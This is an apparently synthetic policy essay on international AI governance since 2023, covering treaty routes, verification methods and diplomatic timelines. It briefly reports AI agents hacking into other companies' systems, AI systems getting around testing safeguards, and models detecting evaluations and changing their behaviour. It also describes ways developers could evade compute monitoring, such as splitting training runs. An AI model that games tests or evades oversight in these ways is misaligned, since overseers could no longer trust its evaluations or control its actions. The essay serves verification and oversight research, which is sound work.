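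Commercial incentives mainly affected membership. Airlines wanted to land in the United States, chemical companies wanted to keep their export markets, and countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost access to trade in the chemicals it covered. All three regimes eventually included nearly every country. The biological convention attracted almost as many without such incentives, but it required much less of them. The Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions did not lead to inspections, which nobody thought necessary for ozone, and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors in 1986 without any commercial incentive.

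Voting rules mattered less than one might expect from the model of reluctant members. The Stockholm conference worked by consensus and still agreed to inspection, because the reluctant government changed its mind. The test ban's supporters got around the consensus rule in Geneva, but the treaty still needed ratification. In both cases the decision depended on a few powerful states.

Six possible conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. In biology, for example, secrecy and the lack of a good method occurred together, so we cannot tell from that case which did more damage. Historians might also disagree about whether a condition was present. Some supporters of the biological protocol would insist that they had a good enough method.

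Governments can also control how much outside scrutiny a modest function involves, and the functions that contributed most to later checks already involved some. ICAO's voluntary assessors visited ministries, observers attended exercises after Helsinki when hosts invited them, and seismologists in one country analysed signals from another. Governments could see how the work would go, and negotiators could copy the parts that succeeded. In the biological convention's annual exchange and in aviation's first fifty years, states mainly reported on themselves, and very little developed from that.

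Governments may more readily allow a little scrutiny in areas where they would later have allowed more anyway, in which case the early scrutiny resulted from their willingness rather than causing it. The failed visits between Russia, Britain and the United States also show that rehearsing access can end badly. But the Swedish seismologists spent eighteen years testing a system for a treaty that nobody was negotiating for most of that time, and the system was ready when governments became willing.

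## Have the international AI functions created since 2023 become more intrusive?

Governments have created five main international functions for advanced AI since 2023, and none gives outsiders a right to see anything a state could otherwise withhold. One has moved up a level on the ladder of access, from a voluntary code to self-reporting. The other four have gained members or produced more, but the people who run them have no more access than at the start.

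| Function | Began | Access at the start | Access in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | October 2023 | None, only a voluntary code | Self-reports by companies |
| International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | Published research | Published research |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Self-reports by governments | Self-reports by governments |
| Network of national AI institutes | November 2024 | Joint tests of downloadable models | Joint tests, with no right to unreleased models |
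| UN scientific panel and dialogue | August 2025 | Published research | Published research |

### Two panels that read published research

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, backed a joint review of the science of AI risk. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the review. Its founding statement limited it to summarising existing research and ruled out policy recommendations. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and February 2026. The team has also begun to issue shorter updates between editions, but it still cannot require a company or a government to show it anything.

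The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has similar limits. Under the General Assembly resolution that created the panel on 26 August 2025, its forty members are to analyse existing research, leave out military uses, and write a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and launched their preliminary report on 1 July, just before the first UN dialogue on AI opened in Geneva.

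When the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States was one of two that voted against. The panel asks for no access, so fear of exposing secrets can hardly explain the American vote. The United States seems to object to the UN having any role, and better protection for secrets would not remove that objection.

The dialogue has mainly brought more countries into discussions of AI. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to UN News' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The meeting ends with a summary by its chairs, who cannot commit governments to anything.

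### Reports that nobody checks

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through what they called the Hiroshima process. The code already encouraged "independent external testing". In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, introduced a seven-part questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, but nobody visits the companies to check them. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

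This is the one function that has clearly become more intrusive, and the change took only about fifteen months. It was an easy change to make because companies choose whether to file the reports, and no government gave up any control.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the only binding treaty in the group. It opened its framework convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed that day. Each government that joins must report to the conference of the parties within two years. It must also have independent oversight of AI, but it sets up its own domestic overseers.

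Article 3 of the convention excludes most of what an inspector would want to see. A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. It also mostly exempts systems still in research and development until they are made available for use. For private companies, a government may either apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures".

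These exemptions probably helped attract signatures, but they will be hard to remove. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so any one party can keep the exemptions in place. Willing states could add a protocol, but the states that most wanted the national-security exemption would be the least likely to join.

### Joint testing without a right of access

The network of national AI institutes matters more to the incremental thesis than either panel does, because inspectors could use its testing methods. Ten members, not including China, launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

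For the network's first joint exercise, staff from several institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. They examined its general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its ability in different languages. Later exercises covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but no member accepted a duty to let the others test an unreleased model.

The institutes have changed their names and, to some extent, their purpose. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

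The new name may do little harm. It drops a word that had become politically awkward, and a group that concentrates on measurement still keeps the skill that inspectors would need. The American instructions are a more serious obstacle, because one of the institutes best able to design international tests must now also resist foreign rules.

Two of the institutes did gain deeper access, but not through the network. In late 2024 British and American staff jointly tested two American models before their release, first an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They looked for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, among other things.

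This is the most intrusive cross-border testing on record for AI. It relied on the companies' consent and on a partnership the two governments signed in April 2024, seven months before the network launched, so the network cannot have led to the partnership. The two countries are also close allies. By contrast, when the American institute evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it tested models that anyone could download.

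### What leaders asked for in autumn 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Several governments then asked for much more than the existing bodies provide.

On 21 September, the prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland launched the most ambitious appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability levels.

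Leaders or ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed at first. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed, according to UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Five of the network's ten founding members were among the first signers. The other five, the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, were not.

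The call gives some support to both explanations of the Additional Protocol. Its signers cite recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems, much as diplomats in the 1990s cited Iraq. They also want governments to build on existing international mechanisms. But agreeing to "explore" the institution doesn't commit anyone to create it, let alone to admit its inspectors.

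French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Both governments and companies signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks after the meeting, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

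The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The declaration can therefore do little to reassure the governments that signed it about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

The developers promised to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second condition limits the promise more, because a company can meet it by continuing to do what it already does. The wording is hardly firmer than the Hiroshima code's three years earlier.

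Another passage of the Paris Call uses stricter language, committing the signers to "strict compliance" with safety standards and independent evaluation by third parties. But national authorities would oversee compliance and also set or recognise the standards, so a government could choose weak ones, and no international body would check the result.

The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list, but none of the commitments that follow in the Dutch text specifies who would verify what.

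The promises on reporting are more useful. Signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository. This would let outsiders compare developers, which is difficult when each company describes its tests in its own way. The signers also recognised the value of quickly sharing information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

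Macron wants to make membership more valuable. In a video message to the next summit, he argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to enter markets. This is only his suggestion so far, but if a large market adopted the rule, AI companies would face pressure similar to what American airports once put on foreign airlines.

The UN and Barbados held the next summit in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres used it to call for a framework within a year that would include independent oversight and set basic transparency requirements. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

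The summit's own results were much smaller. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses of AI off the agenda. The Bridgetown Call to Action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips and called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks.

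That emphasis on capacity responds to a real shortage. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government with no technical staff could not judge an inspector's findings or contribute its own inspectors. But training such staff does not require access to the laboratories that build the most advanced models.

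### Access inside national borders

Governments have obtained more access at home than they have granted to one another. In August 2024, American officials agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release, and Britain's institute has had similar access through agreements with companies. The arrangements in both countries began as voluntary, and a company could end them.

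The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with technology companies, adds private auditors. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies also said they would try to prevent their systems from hacking. Trump likened the agreement to a constitution and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

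Others saw less in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, included "police yourselves" in a summary of its terms. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly self-regulation.

The accord has since become more specific. It remains nonbinding, but on 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the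 administration was also considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

Google and Meta signed this accord but not the Paris Call. They may have had several reasons, but the choice suggests some companies find outside scrutiny easier to accept when their own government arranges it.

The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. Its AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, request access to it and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. These powers were scheduled to begin in August 2026. They apply to any company that offers such a model in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, but the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

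This gives an international organisation intrusive access, but it is weaker evidence for the incremental thesis than it first appears. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit, so the newer AI functions contributed little to it. The Act's powers rest on decades of European integration, with a common market and an executive that can enforce its rules. Haas could reasonably claim the Act as late evidence for functional spillover, but countries without a similar union cannot easily copy it.

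National access could make later international inspection easier. An international agency cannot enter a private laboratory unless the host government has the legal power to let it in. Because of this problem, nuclear negotiators had to settle in some cases for "every reasonable effort" to provide access. Auditors would also gain experience protecting secrets while testing models. In aviation, one country's checks helped bring about the international audits.

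The White House accord has few of these features. It is voluntary, so it gives the government no new legal power over a laboratory. It covers American companies and puts no pressure on foreign ones. Its auditors can confirm that a model works as its designers intended without learning what a rival government would want to know, such as whether the company is building a weapon for the state or whether another data centre exists elsewhere.

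It could also give American officials an excuse to refuse international inspection, since they can now reply that private auditors already do the work. That would be an example of the substitution thesis, but with a national substitute rather than an international one. No government has yet put a specific inspection proposal to the United States, so nobody has had to use this reply.

It is not yet settled which methods the accord's auditors will use or who will receive their results. Their work could become the basis of a common system if they use the international network's methods and share results with other governments' institutes. If their reports go only to company boards, foreign governments will learn little more than that an audit took place.

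### First steps or the limit?

Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-leader of the Geneva dialogue's safety session, takes the optimistic view. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) calls international scientific consensus "an important first step". She wants to strengthen the institutes that already evaluate models and link their work to the UN panel.

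That link would be useful because the panel could then use test results as well as published papers, but it would not give either body a right to more data. Finlay's main precedent, the founding of ICAO in 1944, is also less encouraging than she suggests, because ICAO did not begin audits until half a century later.

Gill is more cautious about what the UN is proposing. Before the Bridgetown summit he said of Guterres's framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. This is hard to reconcile with independent oversight of advanced models, unless each country supplies the overseers. Gill may have been trying to reassure reluctant governments, or describing the most they would accept.

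Critics of the Paris Call, by contrast, found it too weak. A safety group complained that it has no means of enforcement, and The Next Web noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, doubted that declarations would be enough, saying that "the horse has already bolted" and that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could control the concentration of power in AI. She also wants small countries to buy foreign models only if they can cut them off in an emergency.

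Governments divide largely according to whether they have the technology. Most of those that call for a verifying institution have no leading AI developer to open to inspectors, so they would give up little by committing to one. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, prefers voluntary arrangements with its own companies. China has not signed the Paris Call and did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call at its launch. Raustiala's argument about depth predicts this pattern.

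### What three years can show

Three years is short by the standards of older regimes. Governments took eleven years, for example, to move from announcing military exercises to inspecting them. Most of the AI functions are also less than three years old. The network is two years old, the OECD's reporting scheme is not quite two, and the UN panel is fifteen months old.

The lack of inspection so far is only weak evidence about whether it will ever come, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone gives even odds that today's functions will eventually lead to inspection. If they will, assume that the step is equally likely to come at any time, with an average wait of w years. In that case, the chance of seeing no inspection in three years is e^(−3/w), and Bayes' rule gives the updated probability that inspection will eventually come.

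| Average wait if inspection is coming | Chance of nothing in three years | Belief that it is coming, after three years of nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 37% | 27% |
| 11 years | 76% | 43% |
| 20 years | 86% | 46% |

People who expected quick results should now be much more doubtful, while those who expected AI to move at the pace of the European military agreements have little reason to change their minds. The five functions provide weaker evidence than five independent cases would, because many of the same governments control all of them and one change of policy in Washington or Beijing could affect them all.

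How governments reacted when the subject of access came up is better evidence than how much time has passed. American officials voted against a panel that asked for no access, and the Paris signers protected their "existing practices". But 32 governments have endorsed the idea of exploring an institution that could enable verification, which is further than the UN's advisers were willing to go in 2024. Nobody has yet asked these governments to admit an inspector, so their willingness to do so is untested.

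An international function can sometimes become more intrusive within three years. ICAO's voluntary assessments found weaknesses that led to compulsory audits in about that time. The repository of test results that the Paris signers promised could provide similar evidence about AI developers, but it will contain only what they choose to publish.

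## In what order should AI's steps come, and is there time for them?

Several writers have described how governments might move from today's voluntary AI functions to inspection. They disagree about whether the easy steps should come first, and most worry that AI is advancing too fast for a long series of steps.

### Proposed routes to inspection

The most detailed gradual route is in an appendix to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs using 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's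 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored building, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

The appendix sets out four stages leading to this treaty. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both countries also start tracking chips and researching verification. In the second, they confidentially tell each other once a year what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are. They don't share models or algorithms, but they warn each other before very large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The treaty and its inspectors come in the fourth stage.

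Scher and colleagues call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and give no dates for the stages. They drew on how governments agreed on transparency measures in other fields. In their main text, however, they warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and AI is to speed up its own development. They add that some advances could make reliable verification impossible. Anyone who accepts that warning has a good reason to skip stages.

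Villalobos and Maas would start with a framework convention that already contains specific duties on matters where governments agree. Their route starts with modest commitments among many states, whereas the staged route starts with the two states that have the most to hide.

Other proposals start with verified limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes Haydn Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the NPT and paired with an inspection agency. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues want tamper-proof chips that stop when training reaches a set limit. Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues recommend a conditional safety treaty with mutual verification. The Baruch Plan took this direct approach and failed, but the Chemical Weapons Convention had inspectors from its first day.

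In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer scientist Samar Ansari proposes governing AI in layers: domestic rules first, then checks between pairs of states, then a multilateral treaty. Ansari says that nuclear governance grew this way, from American–Soviet agreements to the NPT, but the dates don't fit very well. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, four years before the superpowers first limited their long-range missiles, and the IAEA was inspecting reactors before either. The order makes more sense as practical advice, because a government needs legal power over its own laboratories before it can open them to foreigners.

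Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that governments will agree on anything important in advance. According to Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the main obstacle is that the United States wants little from other countries on AI, while both great powers guard their best models. Governments also keep changing their minds about what kind of issue AI is. A compromise that officials reach on deepfakes or jobs may collapse when their leaders start to see AI as a military matter. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation and almost failed once heads of government took an interest.

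Leicht therefore expects agreements to follow shocks, such as a serious attack using AI or an arms race that becomes too expensive. Leaders would negotiate them in a hurry and cover only the urgent problem. It would be useful to prepare short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis meeting, and to help countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, learn more about AI.

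Events have partly supported Leicht's view. Leaders did react to AI systems breaking into other companies' networks in 2026, although they issued general declarations rather than making narrow deals. But his favourite precedent, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, also supports a different kind of preparation. Its negotiators could rely on an agency with trained inspectors and a protocol that Iran had already signed. If governments reached a similar deal on AI next year, they would have no trained inspectors to send.

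### What an AI inspector could count

Nuclear inspectors can quantify the danger from enriched uranium. They know roughly how many bombs a state could make from a given weight of it, and that number will be much the same in ten years.

A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no test can prove that it lacks one. Users may later find a way of prompting the model that reveals the ability. The same paper cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy, and it reports that recent models adjust their behaviour when they detect one. An inspector would need considerable skill to notice this adjustment. Most people with that skill work for the developers, so an agency would have to recruit from the companies it inspected.

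Most verification plans avoid these problems by counting chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. The draft treaty, for example, sets a limit of 16 chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. A small laboratory could therefore keep its equipment without being much of a threat, at least while 10²⁴ remained a sensible limit.

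A limit on training operations that looks strict when governments sign the treaty may soon permit models as good as the ones it was meant to prevent, because improving algorithms let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, only four times the limit. The treaty would have to keep lowering the limit, a problem nuclear negotiators never faced because a kilogram of plutonium does not become more powerful over time.

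Developers can also hide a training run by splitting it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an analysis by RAND, an American research institute, of how someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, it would have been enough to run 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each, the level at which monitoring would begin under the draft treaty. Companies have already trained smaller models on computers spread across several continents, though it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones.

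An inspector who finds every chip still has to work out what the chips are doing, and that may reveal the company's most valuable secrets. In October 2026, Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusually deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

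This resembles the impartial agency that Coe and Vaynman suggested for protecting military secrets. The arrangement worked here because Anthropic trusted METR, a non-profit in its own country. A Chinese official reading the same report would have to trust METR's account of the missing evidence. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the official could reasonably want to see it.

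### Which methods are ready

Some verification methods could start almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each of several dozen methods. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, interviewed 18 experts and described six approaches that could each provide separate evidence of compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

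The table draws on both studies, and on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* for the last row.

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Could start now | Requires access to the sites |
| Protecting whistleblowers and interviewing staff | Little preparation | Loyal staff may keep quiet or lie |
| A register of chips and their locations | Under 1 year | Owners may leave chips out |
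| Checking a chip's location remotely | 2–4 years | A cheat might extract the chip's secret key |
| A sealed processor that monitors an existing chip | 2–5 years | Needs a casing that nobody can open unnoticed |
| Meters built into new chips | 1½–4 years, then 4 more to spread | Older chips stay in use |

These figures are rough. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their figures, which assume political determination comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The work would presumably take longer with ordinary levels of interest and funding.

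Some methods also look more mature than they are. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators in those tests were not trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically measured how well the software performs when an operator disguises the work, which is the case that matters to an inspector.

Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. On these estimates, an agreement in 2027 would therefore need foreigners inside data centres, while one in the mid-2030s might rely largely on sealed devices that reveal much less. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make verification possible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. If so, the least intrusive kind of verification will arrive last. Governments that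 want to expand access gradually would have to wait for the tools that make deeper access easier to accept, while those in a hurry would have to accept the most intrusive form first.

### Diplomacy's clock and AI's

AI has been changing much faster than international regimes do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measure of "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months.

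The next table applies that rate to the gaps between steps in earlier regimes, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Step in an earlier regime | Years taken | Doublings at the current rate | What 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone framework convention to binding cuts | 2½ | 8 | 4 working years |
| Voluntary to compulsory aviation audits | 3 | 10 | 14 working years |
| Report on Iraq's breach to the Additional Protocol | 6 | 20 | 14,000 working years |
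| Notice of military exercises to inspection | 11 | 37 | Over a billion working years |

The last two results are absurd as forecasts, but they do show that a regime moving at the speed of nuclear safeguards would be dealing with a completely different technology by its second step, unless progress slowed a great deal. Even in the fastest case, AI would go through eight doublings.

The trend probably doesn't measure everything that matters. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Models are much better at work that a computer can check.

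Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with internal figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the task lengths estimated from METR's measure are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At a doubling every 3.6 months, these gaps amount to a delay of only about a year and a half. More importantly, Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October. If that continues, diplomats have considerably more time than the table implies.

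The trend could also speed up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which summarizes METR's work at Anthropic, the company's AI is now improving about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. Forecasters disagree about all this, but mostly about whether governments have a few years or a decade. Few of the older regimes would have completed two steps even in a decade.

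There is a second deadline for hardware, because governments can require special features in AI chips only while a few countries control the factories that make them. Ansari thinks this control could weaken by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. If engineers began work on chip meters at the start of 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035, according to published estimates. If they began three years later, wide use would come after the pessimistic date and possibly after the optimistic one.

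### How much time preparation can save

Supporters of the incremental thesis have a strong reply to the argument about speed. Early work can make the later step much shorter, because engineers can start before diplomats reach an agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want researchers to prepare now for a time when governments are far more worried about AI.

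Suppose a monitoring device takes four years to develop, and a crisis three years from now makes governments willing, for two years, to accept inspectors. If development starts with the crisis, the device is ready in year seven, when governments are no longer willing. If development starts today, the device is ready in year four, with a year to spare.

Preparation may also make governments more willing to accept limits on AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether states are able to check one another. A leader who hears that nobody knows how to verify a limit has an easy reason to refuse it. But the ability to verify is not always enough, since good seismic instruments did not persuade the American Senate to ratify the test ban.

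Only some low-intrusion functions save time in this way. Inspectors could use research on instruments, and even an incomplete list of data centres would give them something to check. A joint declaration by two presidents would give them nothing they could use. In the staged route, the confidential disclosures are therefore more valuable than the declaration that precedes them. The disclosures would be weak evidence that either side was honest, but they would commit each government to an account that inspectors could later test.

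Recording where AI chips go is especially urgent because the records become harder to reconstruct every year. Inspectors in North Korea had similar trouble reconstructing the country's past plutonium production. If nobody tracks chips after they leave the factory, future inspectors may have to trace millions of them. Scher and Thiergart include tracking chips and their supply chain among the tasks that must start early, along with protecting models from theft and building data centres that rival states would both trust.

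Bodies with no access of their own can contribute to this work. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has already written a brief on verifying advanced AI. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the brief covers ways to confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. An expert panel that studies how to verify AI systems is more useful to a future inspectorate than one that only describes the risks.

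AI might shorten the preparation, since it is improving fastest at work like designing and checking hardware. It will do less to shorten the years it takes owners to replace old chips. It could also help a government cheat, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand highly capable AI.

### Designs to keep an agreement moving

Preparation is no use if the first agreement becomes permanent. Negotiators have several ways to make that less likely, some much better tested than others.

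Dated reviews have many precedents, but they guarantee only that governments will meet, and their record is mixed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention both have review conferences about every five years. The biological weapons reviews led to an annual exchange of reports, but never to inspections.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has reviews every three years but no end date, so its members could hold a review and change nothing. The 1995 NPT conference put more pressure on governments because they had to decide how long the NPT would last. Three years is also long enough for AI's time horizon to double ten times, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval between reviews may need to be shorter.

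An agreement on reporting could instead expire unless its members adopted some form of inspection by a set date. The deadline would stop reporting from becoming a comfortable substitute for inspection. But it would also let opponents of inspection end the reporting scheme by waiting, so it makes sense only if most members would want to keep the scheme.

Triggers agreed in advance are less tested. Governments would agree now to begin inspections if a specific event occurs, such as an AI system reaching a certain level of ability. They could then negotiate the details calmly, before anyone knew which country would reach that level first. Treaties have used simple numerical triggers for individual visits. The Stockholm agreement, for example, required observers at military exercises above a certain size. But governments did not use a technological milestone to start inspections in nuclear safeguards,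 aviation or chemical disarmament.

Deciding when the trigger has been met is difficult. A government that dislikes inspectors will dispute the test results, and the weaknesses of AI testing will give it grounds to do so. The size of a training run is easier to measure but becomes a worse indicator of danger as algorithms improve. The trigger also needs to activate measures that are already prepared. If it only starts negotiations, governments will begin them when they have the least time. A badly chosen condition can also block a treaty for decades, as the nuclear test ban's ratification rule has done.

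Trial inspections have the best record of the designs that involve access. Practice visits to chemical plants taught officials how to protect secrets, and the IAEA tried out environmental sampling before adopting it. But failed visits to Russian, British and American biological sites show that trials can also increase suspicion. For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies volunteer for pilots and that national AI institutes run some jointly. They also want skilled teams to try to defeat each method, which would expose weaknesses before a hostile state could exploit them.

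These trials would be easy to start between allies. British and American testers have already examined unreleased models together, so inspecting a data centre would be a natural next step. It would reveal little about China, but it could show whether inspectors can confirm what the chips are doing without learning the company's secrets. No published work has yet shown that they can under realistic conditions.

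Starting with a small group is another way to avoid a weak agreement, and the European Union's growth gives this approach some support. Choosing the members is harder for an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else did. The group therefore has to include the leading developers, however reluctant they are, and then expand quickly. Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear checks are a modest precedent for two rivals starting with each other, although neither country had nuclear weapons to hide.

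Funding verification research from the start is cheaper than any of the other designs and requires the least from governments. Sweden's seismologists and Finland's chemists did such research for years before there was a treaty that could use it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the United States create a dedicated verification project, hire Nvidia to help develop the hardware, and consider working with a similar British programme. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that such tools would let both countries slow down automated AI research without naively trusting each other. Many of the missing parts would not require enormous projects. Scher and Thiergart's middle category of difficulty covers innovations that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

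Research can also become a substitute for inspection, because a government that doesn't want inspectors can ask for another study. The seismologists reduced this risk by running worldwide trials, which showed everyone how well the system worked. An AI programme could do the same by committing, when it is first funded, to a date for testing its instruments in a working data centre with foreign observers present.
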